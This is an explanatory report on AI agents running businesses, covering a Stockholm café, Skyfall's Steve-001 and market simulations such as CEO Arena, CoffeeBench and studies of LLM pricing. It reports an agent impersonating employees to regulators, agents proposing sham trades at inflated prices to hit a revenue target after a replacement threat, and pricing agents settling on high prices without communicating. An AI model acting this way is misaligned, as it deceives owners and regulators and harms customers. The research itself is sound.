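The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Farrant (2026) reported in *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* that Mona handles everything from hiring to ordering supplies. Human baristas make and serve the coffee. Mona hired one of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Mona was still in charge in June, when a columnist visited for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

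The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in two weeks, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* treated as a success. Slightly later, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that sales had passed $5,700 but that less than $5,000 of the original budget was left. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* gave that budget as more than $21,000, so the café had used up over $16,000. New cafés have to buy equipment and furniture before they sell anything, so these figures do not show whether Mona was losing money in an ordinary week.

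Mona was bad at ordering. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

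The bread orders probably did more harm than the tomatoes. PC Gamer reports that Mona arranged contracts with bakeries, then sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes forgot to order any, which left the café without sandwiches. Unwanted tomatoes are a one-time loss, but customers who find no lunch may not come back.

Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, but Petersson told Fortune that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. More seriously, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, PYMNTS reported. A regulator that discovers such an impersonation may stop trusting the business.

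### Steve-001 and its three software businesses

Skyfall AI instead set out to buy businesses that already had customers. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business. Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall's AI would gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. The goal was to double revenue within six months.

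By November, Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and put them under Steve-001, a network of agents that the company calls an AI chief executive. Before acting, Steve uses a computer model of the business to forecast sales and costs. It then compares the forecast with the result, and can change the model or its own code if the forecast was wrong.

The human owner sets the goals and permissions and makes the most important decisions. A separate program, called a policy engine, checks each proposed action against rules about the type of decision, the spending involved and the effect on customers. It then lets Steve act, lets Steve act and notify the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks the action. An owner could, for example, let Steve give refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

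The results are mixed, and all of them come from Skyfall AI, which acquired three businesses for its AI system, Steve-001, to run. Monthly revenue rose by 127.7% at one business, while at another it was still 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Skyfall says revenue at that second business had been falling for five years and has now stabilised. Steve-001 had run the third business for only a week.

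Revenue growth of 127.7% beats Skyfall's target, but the business may not be more profitable. For example, if monthly revenue had risen from $2,000 to $4,554 while Steve spent an extra $3,000 a month on advertising, the owner would be $446 a month worse off. Some of the growth may also have come before Steve took over, because Skyfall measured it over a quarter but said only that Steve had run the business for "over two months". Skyfall plans public dashboards that show each business's goals, decisions and results, but the figures will be hard to check because it will keep the businesses anonymous.

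Steve had at least one problem that a person would probably have solved in minutes. During a website update, a growth agent assigned the work to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

Other services claim to run far more AI companies. The founder of Polsia, for example, says it hosts many. The number of companies is weak evidence of success, because a company that consists only of a website and an AI agent costs very little to create and may never find a customer.

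### Why the businesses got into trouble

These failures had three main causes, and each business had a different mix of them.

| Business | Manipulation by customers | Poor planning | Missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop | Discounts and free goods | Cubes priced below cost | – |
| Newsroom machine | Zero prices and a forged board vote | – | – |
| Andon Market | – | Forgotten policy and lost rota | Employee unable to take payment |
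| Stockholm café | – | Unusable eggs and missing bread | – |
| Skyfall's businesses | – | Two agents passing a task back and forth | Agent without access to the website |

Manipulation did the most damage in the least time. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. The customers in these tests were also unusual, because Anthropic's staff and the journalists had permission to cause trouble and nothing to lose. Ordinary shoppers may not send 140 messages to get a free snack, but a competitor might gain a great deal by tricking an AI chief executive into a ruinous price cut, and it could have its own AI agents send the messages.

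Poor planning was the main problem at the shop and the café, where agents had to keep track of staff, stock and suppliers at the same time. Petersson told Fortune that agents do best in simple businesses, and that an agent handles a single task well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Many of the mistakes came from bad records or a lack of common sense about physical things, so better memory and stock-keeping tools might prevent them without a more intelligent model.

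The AI systems' lack of authority has so far cost less, partly because Andon Labs and Skyfall can step in. More authority would have prevented some delays but made manipulation more expensive. A $30 limit on automatic refunds stops a customer from talking Steve out of $3,000 in one conversation, but a hundred fake customers could still take $30 each unless the owner also limited total refunds.

None of these causes fully explains the illegal onion contract or Mona's emails. The engineer did not have to trick Seymour Cash into the contract, only propose it. Mona may have used employees' names because it expected regulators to want a human contact. If so, a person with the authority to deal with regulators would have helped, but an honest manager without that authority would have asked for help.

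### Has an AI-run firm beaten a human-run rival?

None of these cases shows an AI-run firm beating a comparable firm run by people. In June 2026, Petersson said he didn't think people could "do much better" at running the machine in Anthropic's office, but nobody ran a second machine under a human manager for comparison. His company still estimates that a skilled person would do far better than the best models on Vending-Bench 2.

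Andon Market and the Stockholm café compete with ordinary shops and cafés, but they get news coverage and curious visitors, an advantage that later AI-run firms would lack. Luna wrote in a post that novelty brings customers in only once. Both businesses still pay human workers, so the AI system can save at most the cost of a manager.

Skyfall's growing business is the best candidate, because it had paying customers before the AI system took over. But Skyfall compares the business with its own past, and a new human owner who brought money and attention might also have increased revenue. A fairer test would be to split several similar businesses between Steve and human managers with the same budgets, then compare profits after a year. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups but plans to run all of them on Steve.

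An AI chief executive might change a market without being better than a person. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* points out that the cost of management makes small businesses expensive to buy and run. Suppose a business earns $80,000 a year before paying its manager. An investor who hires someone for $90,000 loses $10,000. If an AI system costs $10,000 and its poor management reduces earnings to $50,000, the investor still makes $40,000. AI-run firms could therefore spread first among businesses too small to support a hired manager. Their main rivals there would be owners who do the work themselves and other AI-run firms.

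## What happens when several AI-run firms share a market

NovaMind's competitor in CEO-Bench had no prices or bank account, whereas a real rival can match a price cut, copy an advertising campaign or go bankrupt. To study how rivals affect each other, Yan and colleagues built CEO Arena, a simulation in which eight AI-run firms share one market. Most of the firms lost money, and the two most profitable models had very different effects on the other firms' profits.

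### Eight equal firms

Each firm starts with $500,000 in cash and the same stock of three products, priced at $40, $75 and $135. Its AI chief executive buys stock, sets prices and decides how much to spend on advertising, product development, customer support and capacity. It can revise these decisions once a week for 500 days. The simulation waits for all eight firms before it moves on, so a fast model cannot act before a slow one.

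An AI chief executive can read its own firm's accounts and the public prices of its rivals, but not the rivals' accounts or plans. The firms cannot send each other messages. A firm's result is its final cash plus the liquidation value of its remaining stock, minus the $516,000 its cash and stock were worth at the start. A firm that ends a day with negative cash goes bankrupt and leaves the market.

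Yan and colleagues ran nine line-ups of firms. One contained all eight models, and in each of the others a rule-based baseline replaced one model. The baseline keeps the starting prices, spends $175 a day on advertising, development and service, and does not respond to rivals. Each line-up ran under three sets of random events, giving 27 markets and 216 company results.

### How a firm wins a customer

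In ordinary conditions, the market offers about 690 possible sales a day. For each one, the simulation gives every available product an appeal score, which rises with quality, good service and advertising and falls with price. Not buying anything has a score too. If each firm sold only one product, the chance that a customer chose firm 1 would be:

exp(v₁) / [exp(v₀) + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + …]

Here v₁ and v₂ are the appeal of firms 1 and 2, v₀ is the appeal of not buying, and exp(v) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power v. Economists call this a multinomial logit model. Every firm's appeal is in the denominator, so a firm can lose sales just because a rival has improved.

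Suppose that there are two firms and that not buying has an appeal of 0:

| Appeal of the two firms | First firm's share | Second firm's share | No purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 and 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% |

When the first firm raises its appeal from 1 to 2, its share grows by 24 percentage points. About 18 of those points come from its rival, and fewer than 7 from people who would otherwise have bought nothing. If the second firm then makes the same improvement, each has 47%, less than 5 points above where it started. Both could easily have spent more on the improvement than the extra sales are worth, but if either firm reversed it alone, its share would fall to 24%.

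In ordinary conditions, cutting a product's price by $10 also adds 0.55 to its appeal for mainstream customers, but only about 0.16 for premium customers. A firm that charges slightly more than its rivals therefore keeps most of its customers, especially the premium ones.

### A firm's own gain and its effect on rivals

The average firm lost about $107,000, roughly a fifth of what it started with. Of the 216 firms, 145 ended with a loss and 16 went bankrupt.

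The fixed rule also did worse against AI rivals than against other rules. When Yan and colleagues chose it, they tested it in markets of nine rule-based firms, where it made an average profit of $79,000 in the final tests and none of the 675 firms went bankrupt. Among AI-run firms, it lost an average of $47,000, even though it had one fewer rival. The two sets of markets had different random events, but AI rivals seem to make a market less profitable even when most of them make no profit themselves.

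A ranking by profit does not separate money a firm earned through good management from money it took from its rivals. Yan and colleagues therefore compare the market of eight models with one in which the rule replaces one model. The random events and the other seven models stay the same, though every firm can react. The model's own gain is its result minus the rule's result. Its effect on rivals is the change in the other seven firms' combined result, and the two figures add up to the change in the market total. The table gives averages in thousands of dollars.

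| AI chief executive | Average result | Bankruptcies in 24 runs | Own gain over the rule | Effect on seven rivals | Change in market total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | 0 | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | 0 | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | 0 | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 1 | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0 | −53 | +109 | +56 |
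| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 3 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 3 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 9 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

GPT-6 Astra gained $116,000 over the rule and raised the market total by $467,000. The eight firms still lost money overall, but less with Astra running one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $132,000 and lowered the total by $90,000. An investor who owned only the model's firm would slightly prefer Sol as its chief executive, while an investor with equal shares in all eight firms would strongly prefer Astra.

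Customers might prefer Sol, whose firms sold about 29,800 units on average, compared with 23,300 for Astra's. The market total counts only the firms' results, and firms can lose profits because they charge less or offer more. A negative effect on the total may therefore partly reflect healthy competition, but Yan and colleagues did not measure how well customers did.

Whether Astra helps its rivals also depends on what it is compared with. Under one set of random events, Yan and colleagues tried a second replacement, a passive firm that kept its starting settings for all 500 days. The other seven firms did $152,000 worse with Astra than with the passive firm, but $170,000 better than with the rule. With Sol, they did more than $330,000 worse than with either replacement. Under another set of events, though, Sol's rivals did $197,000 better with it than with the rule.

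Sonnet 5 may have done poorly partly because each decision had limits on time, amount of text and number of replies. In 24% of weeks it failed to submit a decision within those limits, so its old settings stayed in force.

### Why rivals' profits change

Sol probably hurt its rivals mainly by taking their customers. It won 13,000 to 16,000 more orders than the rule did in its place, while Astra won 6,000 to 7,000 more. Sol also spent more than twice as much on advertising as Astra. With Sol in the market, the other seven firms took in $1.07 million less revenue but cut their spending by only $880,000.

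Astra's rivals also lost revenue, about $437,000, but they cut spending by $793,000. They did better because they spent less, not because Astra left them more customers. They may have cut spending in reaction to Astra, or they may just have been more careful in those runs.

An AI chief executive can also follow a rival's prices down. Doubao's notes show it responding to DeepSeek V4 Pro in all three markets where eight models competed. On day 28 of one run, Doubao matched its rival's list prices of $72 and $130, then added discounts that lowered its own prices to $67 and $120. The more expensive product cost Doubao $85 per unit, so the discount cut the profit on each sale from $45 to $35.

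Those price cuts explain less of the difference in scores than they appear to. In one comparison, Doubao scored $151,000 lower with DeepSeek Pro in the market than with the rule. With the rule, Doubao went bankrupt on day 110, but the large stock of goods it still held counted towards its score. With DeepSeek Pro, it lasted until day 304 and had almost nothing left, so it scored lower despite surviving longer.

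Firms may also be drawn into matching a rival's investment. Sonnet 5 spent more on improving its products when it competed with Sol than when the rule replaced Sol. In one run, the extra spending came with $307,000 more revenue by day 370 but cost more than the additional sales earned, and Sonnet 5 went bankrupt the next day. This looks like the spending race in the two-firm example, though Yan and colleagues did not test whether Sol's behaviour caused the extra spending.

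The evidence for effects between particular firms is weak. Each of the eight models could affect seven rivals, which gives 56 possible effects. Yan and colleagues measured each one five times, three of them under the same set of random events. Only four effects had an average larger than their standard deviation, which measures how much the five results varied. If no model affected any other and the results varied randomly around zero, about five of the 56 would pass this test by chance.

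In three runs under the same random events, Qwen's effect on DeepSeek Pro was a gain of $112,000, a loss of $100,000 and a gain of $79,000. The effects on the whole market were steadier. Astra raised the total under all three sets of events, while DeepSeek Pro, Sonnet 5 and Doubao lowered it under all three. Which model runs a firm seems to matter to the market, but nobody can yet predict which rivals it will help or hurt.

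### Rivals, suppliers and shops

All of CEO Arena's firms are direct competitors. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a supply chain with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A separate AI agent runs each firm and tries to maximize its profit over 90 days. The tested model runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The table shows average profits in thousands of dollars.

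| Who runs the tested roaster | Tested roaster | Rival roaster | Two farmers | Two retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | 3.2 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 10.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | −1.0 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 29.5 |

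As in CEO Arena, Astra raised the market's total profit compared with a fixed rule. But in CoffeeBench its direct rival earned almost $7,000 less, while the farmers and retailers earned more. These results support the finding that Astra makes a market more profitable, but not that it helps its competitors.

Sonnet 5.5 earned $1,500 more than Astra, while the six firms together earned about $10,000 less. The difference came largely from the farmers. Sonnet 5.5 offered them 15% less on average than they asked and paid about $4 a kilogram, compared with $5 to $7 for other models. With only two roasters to sell to, the farmers had little choice. Such hard bargaining would probably work less well in a market with ten roasters.

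An AI-run firm can also damage its rival without making money itself. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $200 on average, yet the rival roaster went from a profit of $10,300 to a loss of $1,000. Gemini kept only 8% of its revenue after paying for its coffee, so it competed for supplies and customers at prices that left almost nothing for either roaster. These figures are averages of three runs, and the baseline's profit varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

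The leaders' profits also depended on which models ran the other firms. In shorter, 30-day runs, Astra earned about $3,000 when Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms and $7,400 when a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash, ran them. The first companies to appoint a good AI chief executive may therefore lose some of their advantage once their rivals, suppliers and customers have one too.

None of the tested models messaged the rival roaster or traded with it while their goal was profit. Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and threatened to replace any agent that missed it. Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Consumers would pay at most $30, but each firm could record $30,000 in revenue.

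Such trades went ahead in all three runs when the rival was another copy of Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in two of three when it was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sonnet 5.5 always refused. A carelessly set target can therefore lead two competitors to cooperate in misleading their owners, but in these runs, adding one sentence that prohibited fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades.

### When AI traders bargain for too long

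Customers in CEO Arena respond to posted prices according to a formula, so they never haggle. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested a market where both sides can haggle. They put 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers in a double auction, similar to a stock exchange, where buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until somebody accepts.

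Each buyer has a maximum price and each seller a minimum, spread evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. Economic theory predicts six trades per round at $2.00. The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that human traders came close to this after a few rounds, even though each knew only their own limit. By the fifth round, their average price was $2.03.

None of the three AI models matched the human traders. GPT-5.4 averaged only two to four trades a round and captured 36% to 67% of the possible gains from trade. For example, if a buyer would pay $2.50 and a seller would accept $1.50, a trade creates $1 of gains for them to share, which they lose if they never agree. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, did best, averaging 6.2 trades at $2.13 in the last round and capturing 91% of the gains.

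The agents usually improved their offers one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost disappeared, and many rounds ended before it could trade. Each round allowed up to 300 turns. Longer rounds might have produced more trades, but firms also face deadlines, such as a bakery that needs flour by Monday.

Struski and colleagues point out that average prices above the competitive level do not prove that AI traders are colluding, because these markets failed to settle at that level even without evidence of collusion. Stubborn bargaining can also make a market fail without a price war. AI-run firms could all stay solvent and still miss deals that would have benefited both sides.

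### Bankruptcies and price wars

CEO Arena gives little evidence that price wars drive AI-run firms out of business. Yan and colleagues describe two bankruptcies in detail, and in both cases the firm's own decisions caused the failure. On day 105 of one run, Doubao raised its target stock of two products to 10,000 units each. The next day its cash fell from $467,000 to $57, and it went bankrupt before its next weekly decision. In another run, DeepSeek Pro set its development budget to $75,000 a day and its advertising budget to more than $63,000 a day, and it was bankrupt three days later. The tools take amounts in cents, so DeepSeek Pro may have meant to set the development budget to $750.

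No firm that followed the rule or kept its starting settings went bankrupt, though these more cautious firms faced the same competition. The starting cash would cover a firm's basic overheads for 1,250 days. A spending check like Skyfall's would probably have prevented both mistakes.

Price wars are much more dangerous when products are identical. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five AI-run firms sell the same good for 365 days. Each firm started with $500 and paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Every buyer looked at a few firms and bought from the cheapest.

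When buyers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. Gemini's firms cut their prices below cost until most had failed, and the survivor then charged about 3.4 times cost. None of Claude Sonnet 4.6's firms failed, and they charged about 1.9 times cost. Price wars therefore depend on the model as well as the market. The same model may also make opposite mistakes in different markets, since GPT-5.4 often undercut its rivals into bankruptcy here but conceded too slowly in the double auction.

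Karten and colleagues also instructed some firms never to sell below cost. With three such firms out of five, more than 80% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 still went bankrupt. When buyers compared all five firms, bankruptcy rates stayed above 65% for every model, even if all five had the instruction. This is probably because the cheapest firm then gets nearly every sale, while the others still have to pay for stock and overheads. Real markets could become more like this one if shoppers use AI agents to compare every seller.

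The simulation probably exaggerates how often firms would fail. It takes 5% of each firm's cash every day as a tax, which would halve an idle reserve in two weeks, so firms have little cash left when sales are poor. CEO Arena's firms have far larger reserves and can also compete on quality and service. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran pricing experiments without bankruptcies in *How language model agents reshape price competition* and found that AI sellers of identical goods could end up near the competitive price or well above it, depending on how firms used the models.

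Neither CEO Arena nor Agent Bazaar allows new firms to enter after others fail. In a real market, a survivor that charged 3.4 times its costs would attract competitors, especially if an AI-run firm were cheap to start. Customers might then see repeated price wars instead of a lasting monopoly, unless potential competitors stayed out because they expected the survivor to cut its prices again as soon as they entered.

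## Whether AI-run firms would keep prices high without agreeing to

In several experiments, AI sellers that could see each other's prices but not exchange messages often settled on prices well above the competitive level, rather than starting price wars like those in Agent Bazaar. Economists usually explain such prices by saying that each firm expects its rivals to punish a price cut. This explains only part of AI sellers' behavior, because most models researchers have tested do not punish price cuts.

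### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two AI-run firms each have a marginal cost of $1 and set their prices once a month. A firm that charges p while its rival charges q sells 10 − 2p + q units, so its profit is (p − 1)(10 − 2p + q). Its best reply to the rival's price is p = (12 + q) / 4. Each firm's price is the best reply to the other's only when both charge $4, so $4 is the competitive price. If both always charged the same price p, each would earn (p − 1)(10 − p), which is highest at the monopoly price of $5.50.

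| Prices | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge $4 | $18 each |
| Both charge $5.50 | $20.25 each |
| One charges $4, the other $5.50 | $22.50 and $13.50 |

If the firms competed for only one month, either could gain by cutting its price from $5.50 to $4. Over many months, the rival can respond. In the simplest response, which economists call a grim trigger, each firm charges $5.50 until one cuts its price, and then both charge $4 forever. The firm that cuts earns $2.25 more in that month and $2.25 less in every later month.

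Whether the cut pays depends on the firm's discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values next month's profit relative to this month's. With a discount factor of 0.9, $100 next month is worth $90 now. Let C be the monthly profit while both firms keep the high price, D the profit in the month of a cut, and N the profit at the competitive price. The two choices are then worth:

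Keep the high price: C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

Cut the price: D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

Keeping the price is at least as good as cutting it when C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In the example, the threshold is (22.50 − 20.25) / (22.50 − 18) = 0.5. A firm keeps its price high if a dollar next month is worth at least 50 cents to it now. The most profitable price cut, to about $4.38, earns $22.78 and raises the threshold to 0.53. The two bookkeeping firms described earlier have the same threshold.

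Smaller price increases need less patience. If the firms aim for $4.50 and a cheater would cut to $4, the threshold is only about 0.17. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that in markets of this kind the threshold always rises with the target price, and shows that it also rises when rivals may fail to notice a cut. In the example, the threshold for $5.50 rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the rival notices a cut only half the time, and to 0.83 if it notices a fifth of the time.

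For most AI-run firms, impatience would not be the main obstacle to keeping prices high. An owner who values $100 in a year's time at $90 today has a yearly discount factor of 0.9, but if the firm can change its prices every day, the daily factor is about 0.9997. A firm that may run out of cash next week is an exception, because it might not survive to earn the later profits.

The condition shows only that high prices can last. Patient firms in the example could sustain any price from $4 to $5.50, and without talking they have no obvious way to choose one. As Bichler and colleagues point out, the theory does not predict which of these outcomes a particular pricing system will reach, so researchers have had to run experiments.

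### From learning programs to language models

According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the modern experiments began with Calvano and colleagues in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. The program tries prices at random at first and gradually settles on those with the best record. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both later returned to the high price.

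Other economists argue that these programs may reach high prices because they stop experimenting too soon. Q-learning is also impractical for most companies, because it can need millions of rounds of practice. Still, pricing software seems to have had a similar effect in at least one real market. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

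Language models can set prices without practice because their training already covers a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested GPT-4 in a market of two firms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment in detail. Each agent set a price in each of 300 rounds. It had access to the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales, profits and notes, but not to the formula that determined demand. The agents quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level.

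A small change in the agent's instructions had a large effect on prices. Both versions told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one also warned against undermining profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor could increase sales. Prices were higher with the warning, sometimes even above the monopoly price. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs with the warning ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% of runs with the remark about sales. An owner could therefore raise prices with advice that sounds like ordinary caution.

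Firms can also avoid competition by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), two firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents chose how much to produce of two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply. The firms gradually divided the market without communicating, each withdrawing from the product that its rival made more cheaply. Some specialisation makes sense when costs differ, but a complete withdrawal leaves each product with a single seller. Combined market shares can hide this division. If the two products have equal sales, the combined HHI is 5,000 whether the firms share both products equally or each has a monopoly of one.

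Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, also found that firms run by language models produced too little when they competed with one another. The price peaked at either two or three times the competitive level, since the paper describes the peak both as 200% of that level and as 200% above it. Incompetence is unlikely to explain the low output, because the same models chose nearly optimal quantities when their rivals followed fixed or simple profit-maximising rules, and in markets with more firms, mainly the larger firms held back production.

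### Which differences between sellers lower prices

Most of these experiments use identical sellers, but real firms differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost $1 to produce. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

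| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that had stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that was still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
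| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The patient sellers had instructions to use a discount factor of 0.95, and the impatient ones a factor of 0, so that only the current round mattered. Unequal patience roughly halved the price increase. The theory predicts a bigger drop, all the way to $1.47, because a seller that ignores the future has no reason to fear punishment. In one typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. Given the patient seller's price, the impatient one would have earned the most by charging about $1.55, according to the experiment's demand formula.

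Unequal data had a slightly larger effect. The seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at about $1.60 and did not respond when the other tried charging more. The better-informed seller then settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. Prices also stayed low when a language model faced a Q-learning program, whose prices fluctuated and did not respond to the model's attempts to hold a steady price.

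When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a less capable 14-billion-parameter one, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. The pair took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two equal models did, but ended at almost the same price. An AI-run firm with a weaker model would therefore not necessarily bring prices down.

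The figures for three or more sellers understate how far prices exceeded the competitive level, because they use the competitive price for two sellers. That price falls as sellers join the market. For the same market, Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, calculate that it is $1.37 with three sellers and $1.33 with four. The same formula gives about $1.31 with five. Three sellers charged 46% more than the competitive price for their number, four charged 23% more and five about 15% more. Three sellers charged $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of their size, although models might choose that price anyway because it is a round number.

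Extra sellers still made it harder to keep prices high. Two sellers took about 200 rounds to settle, four took about 540, and five never settled. A likelier reason than impatience is that five sellers have more trouble finding a common price and working out who has left it. The sellers were probably patient enough, because their discount factor was 0.95. If a cheater makes its most profitable cut, the threshold discount factor for keeping the monopoly price in this market is about 0.39 with two sellers and 0.62 with five.

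A newer model, GPT-5-mini, set more extreme prices. Two patient copies charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price, and two impatient copies charged $1.05, barely more than cost. Under the demand formula, sellers that charge $2.31 earn only about 7% more than at the competitive price, while the monopoly price would earn them 51% more. Unequal patience or data lowered the patient copies' prices, but only to 36% and 42% above the competitive level, so these differences may protect customers less when the models are stronger.

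### How a firm uses its model

Two firms can also use the same kind of model in different ways. Bichler and colleagues compared two kinds of seller in a market for identical goods, where the seller with the lower price won every sale. A "full-record" seller read the complete price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. A "summary" seller saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned a probability to each price on a list, and software drew its prices according to those probabilities.

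Two full-record sellers kept prices high, and customers received only 15% of the gains from trade. With two summary sellers, prices fell close to cost and customers received 95%. Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market where the products differed. Letting the model choose probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price removed about half of the price increase, and so did summarising the history. With all the summary seller's features, the price rose only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

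An owner might choose the summary method just to save money on computing, and so lower prices by accident. Against four older learning algorithms, a seller using this method earned 71% to 72% of the industry's profit, mostly by undercutting them. AI pricing could therefore spread in some markets because it sets lower prices than older software.

In one run that paired the two kinds of seller, the full-record seller held its price at the maximum allowed. The other seller could see that price and undercut it slightly about a third of the time, earning 66% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. When the other seller couldn't see its rival's price, prices moved in cycles and were on average 28% lower, but they stayed well above the competitive level. Hiding prices is therefore less effective at lowering them when one firm keeps its own price high for others to follow.

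A language model can cause even a very simple program to charge high prices. Bichler and colleagues tested one against a rule that raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round, the model matched the rule's price. The two firms then split the customers, so the rule made a sale and raised its price, and the model followed. By round 21 both had reached the maximum price.

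### Sellers from different AI developers

Lee tested whether firms that buy pricing systems from different AI developers are less likely to end up at the same high price. The simulated market had four sellers and used the cheapest models from four developers, with their reasoning set to a minimum. Each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The table shows how much of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing the sellers earned in the last 50 rounds.

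| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra profit | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
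| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have at the competitive price, usually because they charged far too much. Their prices drifted upwards without settling, and many customers stopped buying. A regulator that looked only at profits might mistake this for fierce competition, although customers were paying more than a cartel would have charged.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. On average, sellers earned 31% of the extra profit in the mixed markets and 40% in the single-model markets, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The result depended on which models were present. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before both models mostly stopped changing them. Prices in markets with two Gemini sellers started higher, so they tended to end higher. The market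 with one of each model was the most competitive, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two tests after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, also found that sellers running different models did not always collude less than sellers running the same model. Some of the sellers could exchange messages, so this result is only indirect evidence about markets where firms do not communicate.

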